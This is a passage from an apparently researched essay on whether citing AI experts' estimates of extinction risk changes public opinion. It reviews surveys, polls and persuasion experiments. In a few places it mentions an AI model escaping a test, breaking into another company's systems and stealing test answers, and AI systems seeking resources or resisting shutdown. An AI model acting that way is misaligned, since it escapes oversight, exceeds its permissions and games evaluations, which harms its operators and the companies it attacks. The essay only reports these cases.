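Distrust of AI companies doesn't easily explain why conservatives rejected the executives' warnings. Axios (2026) reported that Republicans now trust most AI companies more than Democrats do. OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and the gap has since grown to 12 points. If trust in the company determined the response, conservatives should have been easier for Altman to persuade. Perhaps people who think well of a company assume it has its product under control. Conservatives may also have heard the warnings as a lead-in to regulation, since Engagious found them wary of bureaucracy in both rounds.

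A more important finding for campaigners may be that participants in the first round supported all six policies in the script whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies in Engagious' recommended message include government testing of AI systems, compulsory reporting of incidents and a "kill switch" for emergencies. A campaigner who only wants support for measures like these may not need to convince anyone, by citing experts or otherwise, that AI could cause extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) recommends a similar change of emphasis and points to campaigns on civil rights, climate and guns as evidence that making an issue more prominent can get it onto the political agenda.

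### What a byline adds

The dial tests changed the speaker and the content together. An experiment can separate them by giving everyone the same text and changing only its supposed author. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, did this with 1,601 Americans and four policy proposals that few people hold firm views on, such as paying salaries to college athletes. Participants rated their support for one proposal from 0 to 100, read a short message arguing for it, and rated it again. One arm learned that a policy expert had written the message, another that an expert AI model had, and a third learned nothing about the author. (An AI model had in fact written all of them.)

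The messages raised support by 10.7 points in the policy-expert arm and by about 9.4 in each of the other two. After adjusting for people's starting views, Gallegos and colleagues estimated that the expert byline added 1.16 points compared with no byline. The confidence interval runs from −0.69 to 3.00, so they can't conclude that the byline helped. It also didn't significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or how willing they were to share it. In the policy-expert arm, 89% of people believed that a human had written the text, so disbelief doesn't explain the result.

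This is weaker evidence against appeals to authority than it seems, because every message already contained them. Gallegos and colleagues had instructed the AI model to include two expert sources and a quotation from an expert. The message about drug imports, for instance, cited the US Food and Drug Administration and quoted one of its senior officials. Readers in the arm with no byline also saw these sources and quotations. The byline was also very weak, because the "policy expert" had no name, only a number that the participant had picked from one to ten.

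The experiment was also too small to rule out effects as modest as those of the 97% climate message, so a byline could be as useful as that message and still produce a null result here. Relative to the spread of the changes in people's answers, the byline's estimated effect is about 0.07, with an upper limit of about 0.19. In the American climate replication, the effects on worry and support for action were both about 0.1 on the same scale.

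In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) varied the source cited for claims about AI itself. They assigned 2,142 Americans to a control group or to one of four short texts. Two texts described how AI could save energy in buildings, and two warned that AI could use as much electricity as a whole country. In each pair, one text cited a scientific source and the other a news article. Participants then rated AI's likely effect on the environment from −100 to 100.

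The warning lowered this rating by 28.4 points when it cited a scientist and by 30.4 when it cited the news. The hopeful text raised it by 20.4 and 20.7 points, respectively. Brodeur and colleagues measured more than a dozen outcomes and found that the messenger made a significant difference to only one, people's interest in buying an AI-enabled fridge. Chance could easily produce one such result among that many outcomes.

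The content, by contrast, affected opinions beyond its subject. People who read the warning about electricity also rated AI's likely effect on humanity 10.5 points lower than the control arm did. This supports the view that describing what AI does can change people's wider opinions of it. The result is weaker evidence on whether scientists are persuasive, because the figures in the news version also came from scientists, so readers had little reason to trust one version more than the other.

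Some studies have found that source labels do matter. *Label Over Logic* (2026) told people that a comment came from a human, an AI system or some combination of the two. The label affected how much they trusted the comment and how highly they rated it, even though they were very familiar with AI. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review, describes an experiment in which people rated an argument as less persuasive when it seemed to come from an "AI expert" rather than a human expert. But people can rate a text highly without changing their minds, and Gallegos and colleagues cite earlier research in which ratings of a political message did not reliably predict its effect. Studies that measured opinions before and after, or against a control arm, are a better guide to persuasion, and so far they support the sceptics' view.

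### Why a report of agreement might still do better

Supporters of consensus cues can reply that none of these studies tested one. An expert byline shows readers that one qualified person wrote a text, but it can't correct a mistaken idea of what the whole field thinks, which is the step the gateway model depends on. AI Impacts' test of arguments about AI risk comes closer to testing a consensus cue, since it includes a message about expert opinion.

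The dial tests didn't use independent scientists either, and the public trusts them much more than company leaders. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026), a May 2026 poll of 1,501 adults, found that 54% trusted independent scientists "a lot" or "some" to make decisions about AI, more than trusted any other group. Only 13% trusted the chief executives of AI companies "a lot", and 34% trusted them "not at all". Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults, found that university AI researchers were the most trusted guides on AI safety. But one in five people trusted nobody, and those who knew least about what AI can do trusted company executives and engineers as much as they trusted academics.

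This distinction may also soften the Annenberg result. Those surveys asked about "scientists working on artificial intelligence", which covers both professors at public universities and employees of OpenAI, so the middling average could combine a good score for the professors with a poor one for the employees. If so, campaigners should choose their experts with care. Both kinds of people signed the 2023 statement, and a campaigner can mention Geoffrey Hinton and leave out Sam Altman. ControlAI might find that citing company heads works better on some lawmakers than on others. However, none of these polls asked whether people believe scientists' forecasts about AI, which is different from trusting scientists to make decisions about it.

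By September 2026, even company insiders' warnings seemed to be persuading Americans. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reported on a Politico poll in which most Americans accepted AI leaders' warnings that the technology could destroy humanity. At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. These polls came after the Hugging Face attack, so they can't show how much of the concern was due to the warnings. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes a similar mix of causes in Washington, where that month's warning from Anthropic's head of alignment science alarmed politicians of both parties in a city "already rattled" by the attack.

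Warnings and incidents may well strengthen each other. People who have just heard that an AI system broke into a company's computers might be more willing to listen to a scientist who warns that worse could follow. Engagious removed the executives when it added the incident, so it never tested the two together.

Incidents are also hard for campaigners to rely on because they have to wait for one to happen. Engagious had its story only because the details came out while it was rewriting the script, and Platformer describes the attack as the first publicly known case of its kind. Even then, in Platformer's view, few people seemed ready to face what it implied. The attack showed that AI models can escape a test and break into another company's systems, but not that a future system could kill everyone. No incident could show that in time to be useful. A listener who hears about stolen test answers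 still needs an argument, or the word of someone who has thought about it, to conclude that AI could cause extinction.

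## The view that there is no consensus on extinction risk to report

On this view, the climate results don't transfer to AI because AI researchers have reached no agreement that campaigners could report. Campaigners who say that "97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming" are reporting agreement on a finding. The planet has already warmed, and scientists have measured the warming and spent decades ruling out other explanations. A median extinction estimate of 5%, by contrast, summarises guesses about an event that hasn't happened.

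A median doesn't measure agreement. It would be 5% if every researcher answered 5%, but also if just under half answered 0%, just under half answered 50%, and the few in the middle answered 5%. This is a problem for the gateway belief model, which depends on correcting people's estimates of how many experts agree. Someone who reads that the median is 5% learns the middle answer, but not how many researchers gave an answer close to it.

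Climate scientists study the climate, but most AI researchers don't study whether AI could end humanity. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. AI is also hard to forecast even a few months ahead. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a panel of experts predicted how long a software task AI could complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by the time the task takes a human expert. Their median answer was 3.4 hours, and an Anthropic model reached 3.1 hours in May, before the survey had closed.

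### Criticisms of the AI Impacts survey

Scientific American collected researchers' objections soon after AI Impacts released its 2023 results. Thomas Dietterich, who read the questions and declined to take part, said some tell respondents to assume that machines will outperform people at every task. Not every researcher accepts that assumption, and Dietterich argued that almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most respondents were analyzing the risk carefully.

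The objection about the assumption applies to the broader question on long-run outcomes, and so to the often-quoted 38%, but not to the headline question, which doesn't make that assumption. The doubt about whether the estimates reflect careful analysis is harder to answer, since the whole survey took people about 16 minutes and AI Impacts didn't ask them to defend their estimates.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that it raises extinction without specifying how it would happen, what the AI could do, or when. He also thinks such vague talk distracts from more urgent problems. The missing mechanism matters for a consensus cue because two researchers who both answer 5% may be imagining quite different events.

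Katja Grace, who leads the survey, partly concedes this. In an FAQ that AI Impacts published in October 2025, she writes that it isn't clear how much of the probability refers to literal extinction and how much to other kinds of disempowerment. Some respondents' written comments mentioned outcomes other than extinction. She accepts that shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can therefore mislead. But she defends asking the question, because people have often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and even rough guesses can show that this is false.

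Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, criticised AI Impacts for leaving out the main AI ethics conferences when it chose whom to survey. She also suspected that junior researchers were more likely to reply. She seems to have been right about this, since people with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to respond as the average. However, Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to how likely respondents thought an extremely bad outcome was. They can't make the same check for researchers who publish only at the ethics conferences, because the survey didn't include those researchers.

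Other critics suspect that people already worried about AI were more willing to answer, or that the survey reflects its funders' interests. Some of the funders have ties to effective altruism, a movement known for its concern about AI. Grace replies that money for this kind of work is easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone. To the first objection, she replies that about 95% of people who answered at least one question reached the end. Even if the 5% who dropped out were the least worried, and the least worried 5% of the rest skipped the extinction question, the median would still be 5%. Some people opened the survey and left without answering anything, but they could see at most three pages of questions, and only the third mentioned extinction.

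Grace's best evidence comes from respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%, so committed activists can't be the reason for the headline figure. But critics can use the same evidence, because if people who have barely considered the question give the same median as everyone else, 5% may just be what an educated person writes down for a risk that seems unlikely but not absurd. Grace answers that respondents who had thought about the subject a lot gave similar or somewhat higher estimates.

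The survey's answers depended heavily on wording. When AI Impacts asked when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When it asked about every *occupation*, which is nearly the same thing, the date was 2116. Grace and colleagues also discuss an experiment in which Karger and colleagues (2023) asked college graduates about extinction from AI. Some first saw examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than the others'.

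Grace doubts that AI researchers would shift so far. Someone who believed the chance was one in a million would probably type 0% or 1%, not 5%, and she knows of only one time the effect has appeared. Her doubt is reasonable, but nobody seems to have run the same test on AI researchers. Without the 2024 results, it isn't clear whether their answers have changed since 2023.

### Surveys that give a different picture

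O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London set out to avoid forecasts in *What are AI researchers worried about?* because they think asking for probabilities hides the uncertainty and variety of researchers' views. In the summer of 2024 they asked, among other things, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 written answers into categories by hand. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4% of answers named existential risk.

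The team drew a strong conclusion from that figure in Karanam's article, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*. But the question asked for a single worry, and a researcher who sees a 5% chance of extinction may still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. If not naming a risk meant being unconcerned about it, about nine in ten researchers would be unconcerned about malicious use. Karanam adds that a larger group (4.0%) worried about controlling advanced AI. Together with disempowerment (1.0%) and unspecified fears about safety (1.6%), the total comes to 10% at most.

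The two surveys agree more than their headlines suggest. In the AI Impacts survey, too, more respondents (86%) had substantial or extreme concern about misinformation than about any other scenario. The London survey is larger but not obviously more representative. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. They analysed 4,260 responses from 99,516 invitations, or about 4%, compared with 15% for AI Impacts.

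Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or work experience in machine learning, about a tenth of those invited. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. The two are compatible, since someone can think a risk deserves researchers' attention and also that other people exaggerate it. But campaigners on either side could quote only the result that supports their position.

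Many of these experts hardly knew the arguments. Some 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence", or had only heard the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. (The abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, but 21% is the share who knew it at least fairly well.) A third were equally unfamiliar with the alignment problem, the challenge of getting AI systems to pursue human values and interests. Field suggests that scepticism may come from this unfamiliarity. The supporting correlation is weak (−0.23 between knowing instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated), and it could partly reflect that people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Still, if most experts barely know a central part of the argument that AI could cause extinction, readers have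 less reason to defer to their estimates, whether high or low.

A Delphi study should reveal any view that experts share but a quick survey misses, because experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons, and may then revise their answers. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) took 272 experts through up to three rounds in late 2025, covering 24 kinds of risk. When the experts chose their three top concerns, the researchers found "dispersion rather than consensus". The most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, was picked by 26.8% of experts, only about twice the share expected if choices were spread evenly.

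Assuming no new safeguards, the same experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. However, a catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy, all far short of extinction. Experts could nominate themselves and rated only risks within their own expertise, so they may have been more worried than their colleagues. Even after reading each other's reasons, they disagreed sharply about how likely the worst outcomes were.

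| Survey | What respondents had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | Estimate the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, with no deadline | Median 5% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | Name the one thing that worries them most | 3.4% named existential risk |
| Field | Say whether AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% agreed |
| Field | Say whether catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% agreed |
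| Saeri and colleagues | Estimate the chance that dangerous AI capabilities cause a catastrophe by 2030 | Mean 21.5% |
| Saeri and colleagues | Choose three top concerns from 24 | 21.6% chose dangerous capabilities |

One person could consistently give an answer in line with every row. A researcher might put extinction at 5%, put a 100-billion-dollar disaster by 2030 at 20%, worry more about fake news, and think both that colleagues should take catastrophe seriously and that newspapers exaggerate it. Much of the apparent conflict therefore comes from the questions, which variously measure a person's main worry, the probability of an event and support for a general statement. The samples also differ, so it is hard to say exactly how much is due to wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* has the same difficulty. Its organisers added the word "unimpeded" to the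 AI Impacts question and offered ranges instead of a blank box, so the audience's much higher estimates may partly reflect those changes.

The closest equivalent to the 97% figure for climate scientists comes from a 2022 survey of computational linguists by Michael and colleagues, which Grace and colleagues cite. Of the 327 respondents, 36% agreed and 64% disagreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. A similar consensus message at the time would have had to say that most of these researchers rejected the claim, though opinion may well have changed since.

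### What people have signed since 2023

Because experts' estimates vary widely, campaigners can instead cite a statement that many experts have signed. But the main statements since 2023 show that signatories agree on what to do, without establishing that they share an estimate of the danger.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon. As a cue, the statement shows that people who agree on little else want superintelligence stopped for now. It isn't evidence that scientists agree superintelligence would be fatal, and its wording implies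 that they haven't yet agreed it would be safe.

The July 2026 letter from employees of frontier AI companies is more modest, since its signatories ask only for work on tools to pace AI development. Someone could support that because they fear extinction, worry about unemployment or cyberattacks, or just want the option of slowing down later. The letter is good evidence that a sizeable number of insiders want such tools, but a message that cited it as evidence that they expect a catastrophe would go beyond what they signed.

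Surveys also find more agreement about action than about extinction. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016. Two-thirds of the researchers in the London survey thought that people who create AI systems should be responsible for their real-world effects. The Delphi experts rated how responsible general-purpose AI developers are for each of the 24 risks. For most of the risks, they met a strict test of consensus, with at least 90% of ratings within one point of a high median. A cue about any of these findings would resemble the climate message more closely than a median of 5% does.

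Even the agreement on safety research can be overstated. Pillay (2024) reported in TIME that the researchers in the AI Impacts survey "all agree" on the need to prioritise it, when in fact a large majority, 70%, did.

### Four true sentences

The same difficulty arises when someone writes a cue from a single set of answers. These four sentences describe the 1,321 researchers who answered AI Impacts' headline question. In each, "the chance" means the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.

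- The median AI researcher puts the chance at 5%.
- On average, AI researchers put the chance at 16%.
- Nearly half of AI researchers put the chance at 10% or more.
- AI researchers disagree widely about the chance, and the middle half of their answers run from about 1% to about 20%.

The first sentence sounds like experts agree that the risk is small but real. The second gives odds close to those of Russian roulette. The third suggests that experts are split and that a large group of them is alarmed. The fourth might make a reader think that nobody knows.

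The fourth sentence uses the middle half of the answers because the full range depends on only two of the 1,321 people, the most and the least worried. In a group that size, the full range probably runs from 0% to nearly 100%. Grace and colleagues report that the middle half spans 19 percentage points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so it almost certainly runs from 1% to 20%. AI Impacts has released the anonymised answers, so researchers who want to use the sentence can check.

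The average is the most misleading of the four as a description of what researchers think. A typical reader will take it to be a typical answer, but about three-quarters of the researchers gave an answer below or close to it. The most worried quarter pull it up, and their answers must average at least 30% for the published figures to be correct. The average could be justified as an estimate of the risk itself, because someone who considers every researcher equally likely to be right might sensibly take the mean of their probabilities. But a consensus cue is supposed to describe what the experts think.

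The third sentence depends on which threshold the writer chooses. "Most AI researchers put the chance below 10%" is equally true, since 53% of them did, and it would suit a campaigner on the other side. The share above a threshold can also change when the median doesn't. On the broader question about long-run outcomes, the share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, while the median stayed at 5%. A writer could therefore truthfully report either that alarm had fallen by a fifth or that it hadn't changed.

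A fair message needs both the median and the spread. It might read: "In 2023, AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely it is that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. The middle answer was 5%. About a quarter said 1% or less, and about a quarter said 20% or more." This wording gives the date, keeps the part of the question about disempowerment, and shows that the researchers disagreed. If participants will later rate AI as a whole, they should also learn that 68% of the researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad. Leaving that out seems acceptable if the test is only about extinction.

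The fair version is longer than a climate message and probably less persuasive. It also concedes the sceptics' main point, that AI researchers don't agree about how likely extinction is. Supporters of cues can still reply that the disagreement is worth reporting. Grace and colleagues take the wide spread to mean that there is no strong evidence, understood by all experts, that such an outcome is either certain or implausible. A campaigner could fairly tell people that AI researchers don't agree that the risk is negligible, and many people would find that worrying enough. But the climate experiments give little reason to expect such a message to work, because they tested what happens when people learn that experts agree.

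## Whether the cues raise concern in tests on the public

Nobody seems to have tested an AI consensus cue on close to the scale of the climate experiments. One informal poll included a message about expert opinion, and one pilot study gave such a message to 25 people. Other studies tested similar messages, such as a famous person's warning or a forecast of job losses. None of this work shows that telling the public what AI experts believe makes people more worried about extinction, but the poll and the pilot, which were the most direct tests, were far too small to rule out such an effect.

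### The expert message that came last

The most relevant test began as a side project while Katja Grace and Nathan Young were compiling AI Impacts' list of arguments for AI risk. They wondered whether the arguments they found weakest would also fail with the public. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes the four polls that followed, which reached about 570 people, 500 of them in the main poll. AI Impacts recruited the participants, all in America, through the online service Positly.

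Each participant first estimated how likely it is that very advanced AI, if humanity develops it, will cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment. They then read one of ten short arguments or a control text, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave the estimate again. The control text argued only that AI might contribute substantially to music production, but a line above it introduced it, like the real arguments, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity.

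In the main poll, 65% of people gave the same estimate both times, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. In a sample of 500, that is roughly 100 people raising their estimate and 75 lowering it. If everyone who changed their answer had been equally likely to go either way, a gap at least that wide would appear about 7% of the time. The ten real arguments raised estimates by an average of about 1.3 percentage points.

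The message about expert opinion did worse at raising estimates than any other text. It listed the people best placed to judge the risk, such as AI researchers and forecasting experts. It then said, as worded in AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, that the median expert in these groups often gives "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" to extinction or a comparable loss of human power. (The version on AI Impacts' blog has "0.4% to 5%" instead.) Grace found the result interesting because people constantly cite expert opinion in public to justify concern about extinction.

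The expert message came last, which is evidence against consensus cues, but weak evidence. With 500 people and eleven texts, only about 45 people read each. If all eleven texts had been equally persuasive, the expert message would still have had a one-in-eleven chance of coming last. The music text came third from last, ahead of the expert message and one other genuine argument. Some participants may have taken the introductory line as a hint about which way to change their answers. The music text was also rated third most compelling, perhaps because people were judging whether AI will change music, which is easy to believe.

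The ranking may not be pure noise. Apart from the expert message and the music text, the arguments near the bottom were ones that Grace and Young already thought weak, such as the argument that anything with very large effects also carries large risks. The three most successful arguments described ordinary human problems becoming unmanageable: people use their new power to build a future that others would hate, AI speeds up the invention of other dangerous technologies, and events move too fast for anyone to control. That pattern is plausible, but it is easy to decide afterwards that a losing argument was always weak.

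Individual answers were often baffling. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. Estimates also moved more in both directions when people answered on a slider, probably because it is hard to hit the same number twice without remembering it. People who answered with buttons gave much lower initial estimates, and Young suspects that options such as "<1%" made low answers seem more acceptable.

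Counterarguments had the clearest effect in the exercise. In the first poll, which listed a few under each argument, 21 participants lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. Chance would produce a split that uneven only about 1% of the time. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose on average. The sample of 40 was tiny, and the comparison is between separate polls, but the result is a warning for anyone who uses a consensus cue in public. The counterargument under the expert message cast doubt on these groups' skill at forecasting, and critics will raise the same doubt whether or not the campaigner mentions it.

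The expert message was also a weak consensus cue. It named no expert or survey, and its 5% estimate was lower than many participants' initial estimates. Its failure is therefore little evidence of how people would respond to the signatures on the 2023 statement.

### Asking people whether a text changed them

An expert message did much better in a 2025 pilot study. In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson randomly assigned 100 people in the United States to read one of four texts about catastrophic risks from AI. The first reported experts' concerns. The second explained that AI systems may take their goals too literally and seek resources or resist being switched off to achieve them. The third compared humanity to an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. The fourth told a story in which people gradually lose control of AI.

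After reading the text, participants said whether it had changed their concern about catastrophic risks and their support for federal regulation. Wilson scored the answers from −1 (less) to 3 (much more), with 0 meaning no change.

| Text | Change in concern | Change in support for regulation | Time taken (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' concerns | 1.52 | 1.56 | 1:37 |
| Literal goals | 1.24 | 1.60 | 3:05 |
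| Eight-year-old's company | 1.36 | 1.60 | 3:11 |
| Gradual loss of control | 1.88 | 2.04 | 4:11 |

Across Wilson's four texts, 79% of participants said they were more concerned, but only 20% of those in the AI Impacts poll raised their estimates. Much of that gap probably comes from how the questions were asked. AI Impacts asked people for the same estimate twice and calculated the change, while Wilson asked them directly whether the reading had affected them. People who were already worried might answer "more concerned" to show that they agree with the text, and people who want to be helpful might give the answer they think the researcher wants.

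Wilson also offered three answers for becoming more concerned and only one for becoming less concerned. A person who answered at random would score 1.0 on average and have a 60% chance of counting as more concerned. The real scores were higher, but a score of 1.52 is only 0.52 above the average for random answers. The study also had no control arm.

Twenty of the 100 participants were Wilson's friends and relatives, five for each text. Wilson thanks them for putting up with months of talk about AI risk, so they were almost certainly familiar with the subject already. Wilson recruited the other 80 through Prolific, an online platform that finds and pays survey participants.

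The comparison between the texts is better evidence, because Wilson assigned people at random and the biased question was the same for everyone. On concern, the expert text scored almost exactly the average of the other three. On regulation it scored lowest, but if one participant had chosen the next answer up, it would have tied with two of the others. Wilson found no significant difference among the four texts on either question (p = 0.18 for concern and 0.40 for regulation). With 25 people per text, the margin of error on the difference between any two texts' concern scores is about 0.6, almost as large as the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring texts.

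Wilson interprets an effect size of 0.228 (Cohen's f) as a moderate impact on people's concern. But Cohen's f measures how much concern differed between the four texts, not how much reading any of them changed it. If differences of that size were real, Wilson would have needed a little over 200 participants for an 80% chance of detecting them.

The most useful finding may be that people finished the expert survey in 1 minute 37 seconds on average, including the questions, about half as long as the next quickest took. If a short report of expert opinion does as well as an argument that takes twice as long to read, campaigners have good reason to use it. The pilot is consistent with the expert text doing as well, but also with it doing a good deal worse.

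The expert text also contained more than a consensus cue. It described AI as a possible slow-moving catastrophe that could undermine institutions and human agency, and it listed signatories of a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio. It also stated that people who know more about AI tend to worry more about catastrophe, which would make concern look like a sign of being well informed to readers who believed it.

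Wilson and AI Impacts both used the 5% figure, but AI Impacts gave it as an example of what a median expert thinks, while Wilson wrote that a majority of researchers saw *at least* a 5% chance of extinction or other catastrophic outcomes. Wilson's wording sounds more like agreement and lets readers imagine much higher answers. Wilson also never asked participants for a probability, so they had no estimate of their own to compare with the experts'. Any of these differences, or chance, could explain why one expert message came last and the other came second.

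### Warnings from famous people

The 2023 statement has had far more publicity than either of those texts, but nobody seems to have tested its effect on the public in a randomised experiment. The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise public awareness of threats to humanity, tested news coverage of AI risk in two rounds. Both took place before the statement was published, but several of the news items featured a warning from a well-known person.

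Otto (2023), in *Paper Summary*, describes the first round of tests, which recruited 500 American and Dutch adults. Each group of 50 saw one of ten items, including a video of Elon Musk's warnings, a CNBC article about Stephen Hawking's, and a Dutch newspaper report about a former Google executive's. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

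That 6.8-point rise is about five times the average in the AI Impacts poll. Part of the difference may be real, since a news video is longer and more vivid than a few sentences of argument. But the Observatory had no control group, and participants could easily guess why the question was repeated.

The Observatory's other measure was likely to overstate the items' effect. It counted participants as more aware if they added AI to their list of likely causes of extinction or moved it up the list, but counted those who moved it down as showing no effect. Random changes of mind could therefore only add to the total. On this measure, between 26% and 64% of participants became more aware, depending on the item.

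A CNN segment with Hawking's name in its title did especially well, and Geoffrey Miller, a reader of Otto's post, suggested that Hawking's reputation as a genius might be the reason. Another reader, Jakub Kraus, pointed out that most of the segment is an interview with James Barrat, a documentary maker who speaks well. The CNBC article was mostly about Hawking, but its effect was unremarkable, which suggests that his authority doesn't explain the segment's success.

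The second round, in April 2023, tested seven items on 350 Americans. The Existential Risk Observatory added a question asking people to rate their concern from 0 to 10, and average answers rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points. Articles and videos from The Economist, CNN, CNBC and Time raised concern more than two items from Fox News did. About 58% of participants had at least some trust in Fox News, compared with more than 80% for the other four outlets, so the Observatory suggests that trusted sources are more persuasive.

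The results for two articles in Time cast doubt on that explanation. One, by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, raised extinction estimates by 11 points, while the other, by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy, raised them by about 4, a difference that readers' trust in the magazine can't explain. Both articles raised concern by 1.3 points, which suggests that the extinction estimates are a rather erratic measure. Because every item had different content, the study can't separate the effect of trust in the outlet from that of the quality of the piece. Brodeur and colleagues separated them by attributing similar claims to a scientist or to the news, and found almost no difference.

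The closest thing to a test of the 2023 statement itself is a pair of Rethink Priorities polls. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* (Jamie E and Moss, 2023) reports the second, which began three days after the statement came out. All its respondents read the statement, so there was no comparison group, but in April Rethink Priorities had asked a separate sample the same question about everyday worry. The share of adults who worried at most a little about AI was 71% in April and 68% in June.

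Jamie E and Moss also express the change as a probability. If one person were picked at random from each poll, the June respondent would have about a 52% chance of being the more worried. That corresponds to a d of roughly 0.07, and the true change could have been zero. Worry barely rose, then, over six weeks that ended with some of the best-known people in AI warning of extinction. The news may not have reached everyone in three days, and other events in those weeks could have pushed worry either way, but a large effect on the public would probably have shown up in the polls.

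Polls about the open letter calling for a pause allow a similar comparison. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities told participants that "some" technology leaders had signed it, and 51% supported a pause. The polling company YouGov had found 58% to 61% support with three different wordings, one of which mentioned more than 1,000 signatories. The larger number may not explain the gap of seven points or more, because Rethink Priorities also told its participants that other technology leaders disagreed, and it polled different people. Comparing YouGov's own wordings is a better guide, and support differed by only three points between them.

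### Forecasts about jobs and agreement about benefits

Two further studies are proper experiments but concern other beliefs about AI. Menon and Zhang (2025), in *Future Shock or Future Shrug*, tested forecasts of job losses on 2,440 American adults. They randomly assigned each person to a control group or to one of three messages, which gave 2026, 2030 or 2060 as the year when "transformative AI" would put people out of work.

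The 2026 message generally alarmed people no more than the messages with later dates. Shorter timelines neither raised concern about job losses nor increased support for retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation. When Menon and Zhang pooled the three messages, they found more concern about unemployment than in the control group, but no change in policy views. The university's own account, UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, instead says that shorter timelines made people a little more anxious about their jobs.

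That account adds that the messages did not meaningfully change people's own predictions of when job losses would happen. In the terms of the gateway belief model, the messages failed at the step between learning what others predict and believing it oneself. Participants may have understood that somebody expected mass automation by 2026 without expecting it themselves. The climate message also loses most of its effect at this step.

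The pooled rise in concern is the best evidence so far that a short message containing a forecast can make people worry about AI. But the rise can't be attributed to the forecast alone, because participants also read about the rapid development of models such as Claude, and that description may have worried them regardless of the forecast date. An experiment could separate the two effects by giving one group the description without a forecast.

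Menon and Zhang's result is only a rough guide to the effect of a message about extinction, because a cue could work better or worse for extinction than for job losses. People can picture losing a job, and many have views about their own job. Few have thought much about human extinction, so an expert's opinion might carry more weight, or people might dismiss the whole subject as science fiction.

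The other study, *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI*, tested the gateway model itself in two preregistered experiments. Messages about scientific agreement raised perceived consensus, which was associated with more favourable beliefs about AI and more hope. These beliefs and hope were in turn associated with greater support for AI research and more willingness to raise awareness.

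The message worked more through beliefs among participants who doubted that scientists can work together well, and more through hope among those who were confident that they can. The study recommends combining a report of agreement with evidence that scientists can cooperate effectively.

These experiments support the first step of the model for AI, since people evidently update their idea of what scientists think. The later steps are less certain because the abstract reports only an indirect increase in support, through perceived consensus and then beliefs or hope. As in Kahan's dispute with van der Linden and colleagues, this leaves open whether the messages changed support overall.

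The message was also about AI's benefits. People may accept scientists' agreement more readily when it is good news, and hope is a different response from worry. People told that experts see a 5% chance of extinction are being asked to accept something unpleasant about a technology that many of them use every day.

### How small an effect the tests could detect

A test can fail to find an effect because there isn't one or because the test is too small. To judge whether a test is too small, researchers calculate its power, the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size if that effect exists. They usually aim for 80% power and call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time.

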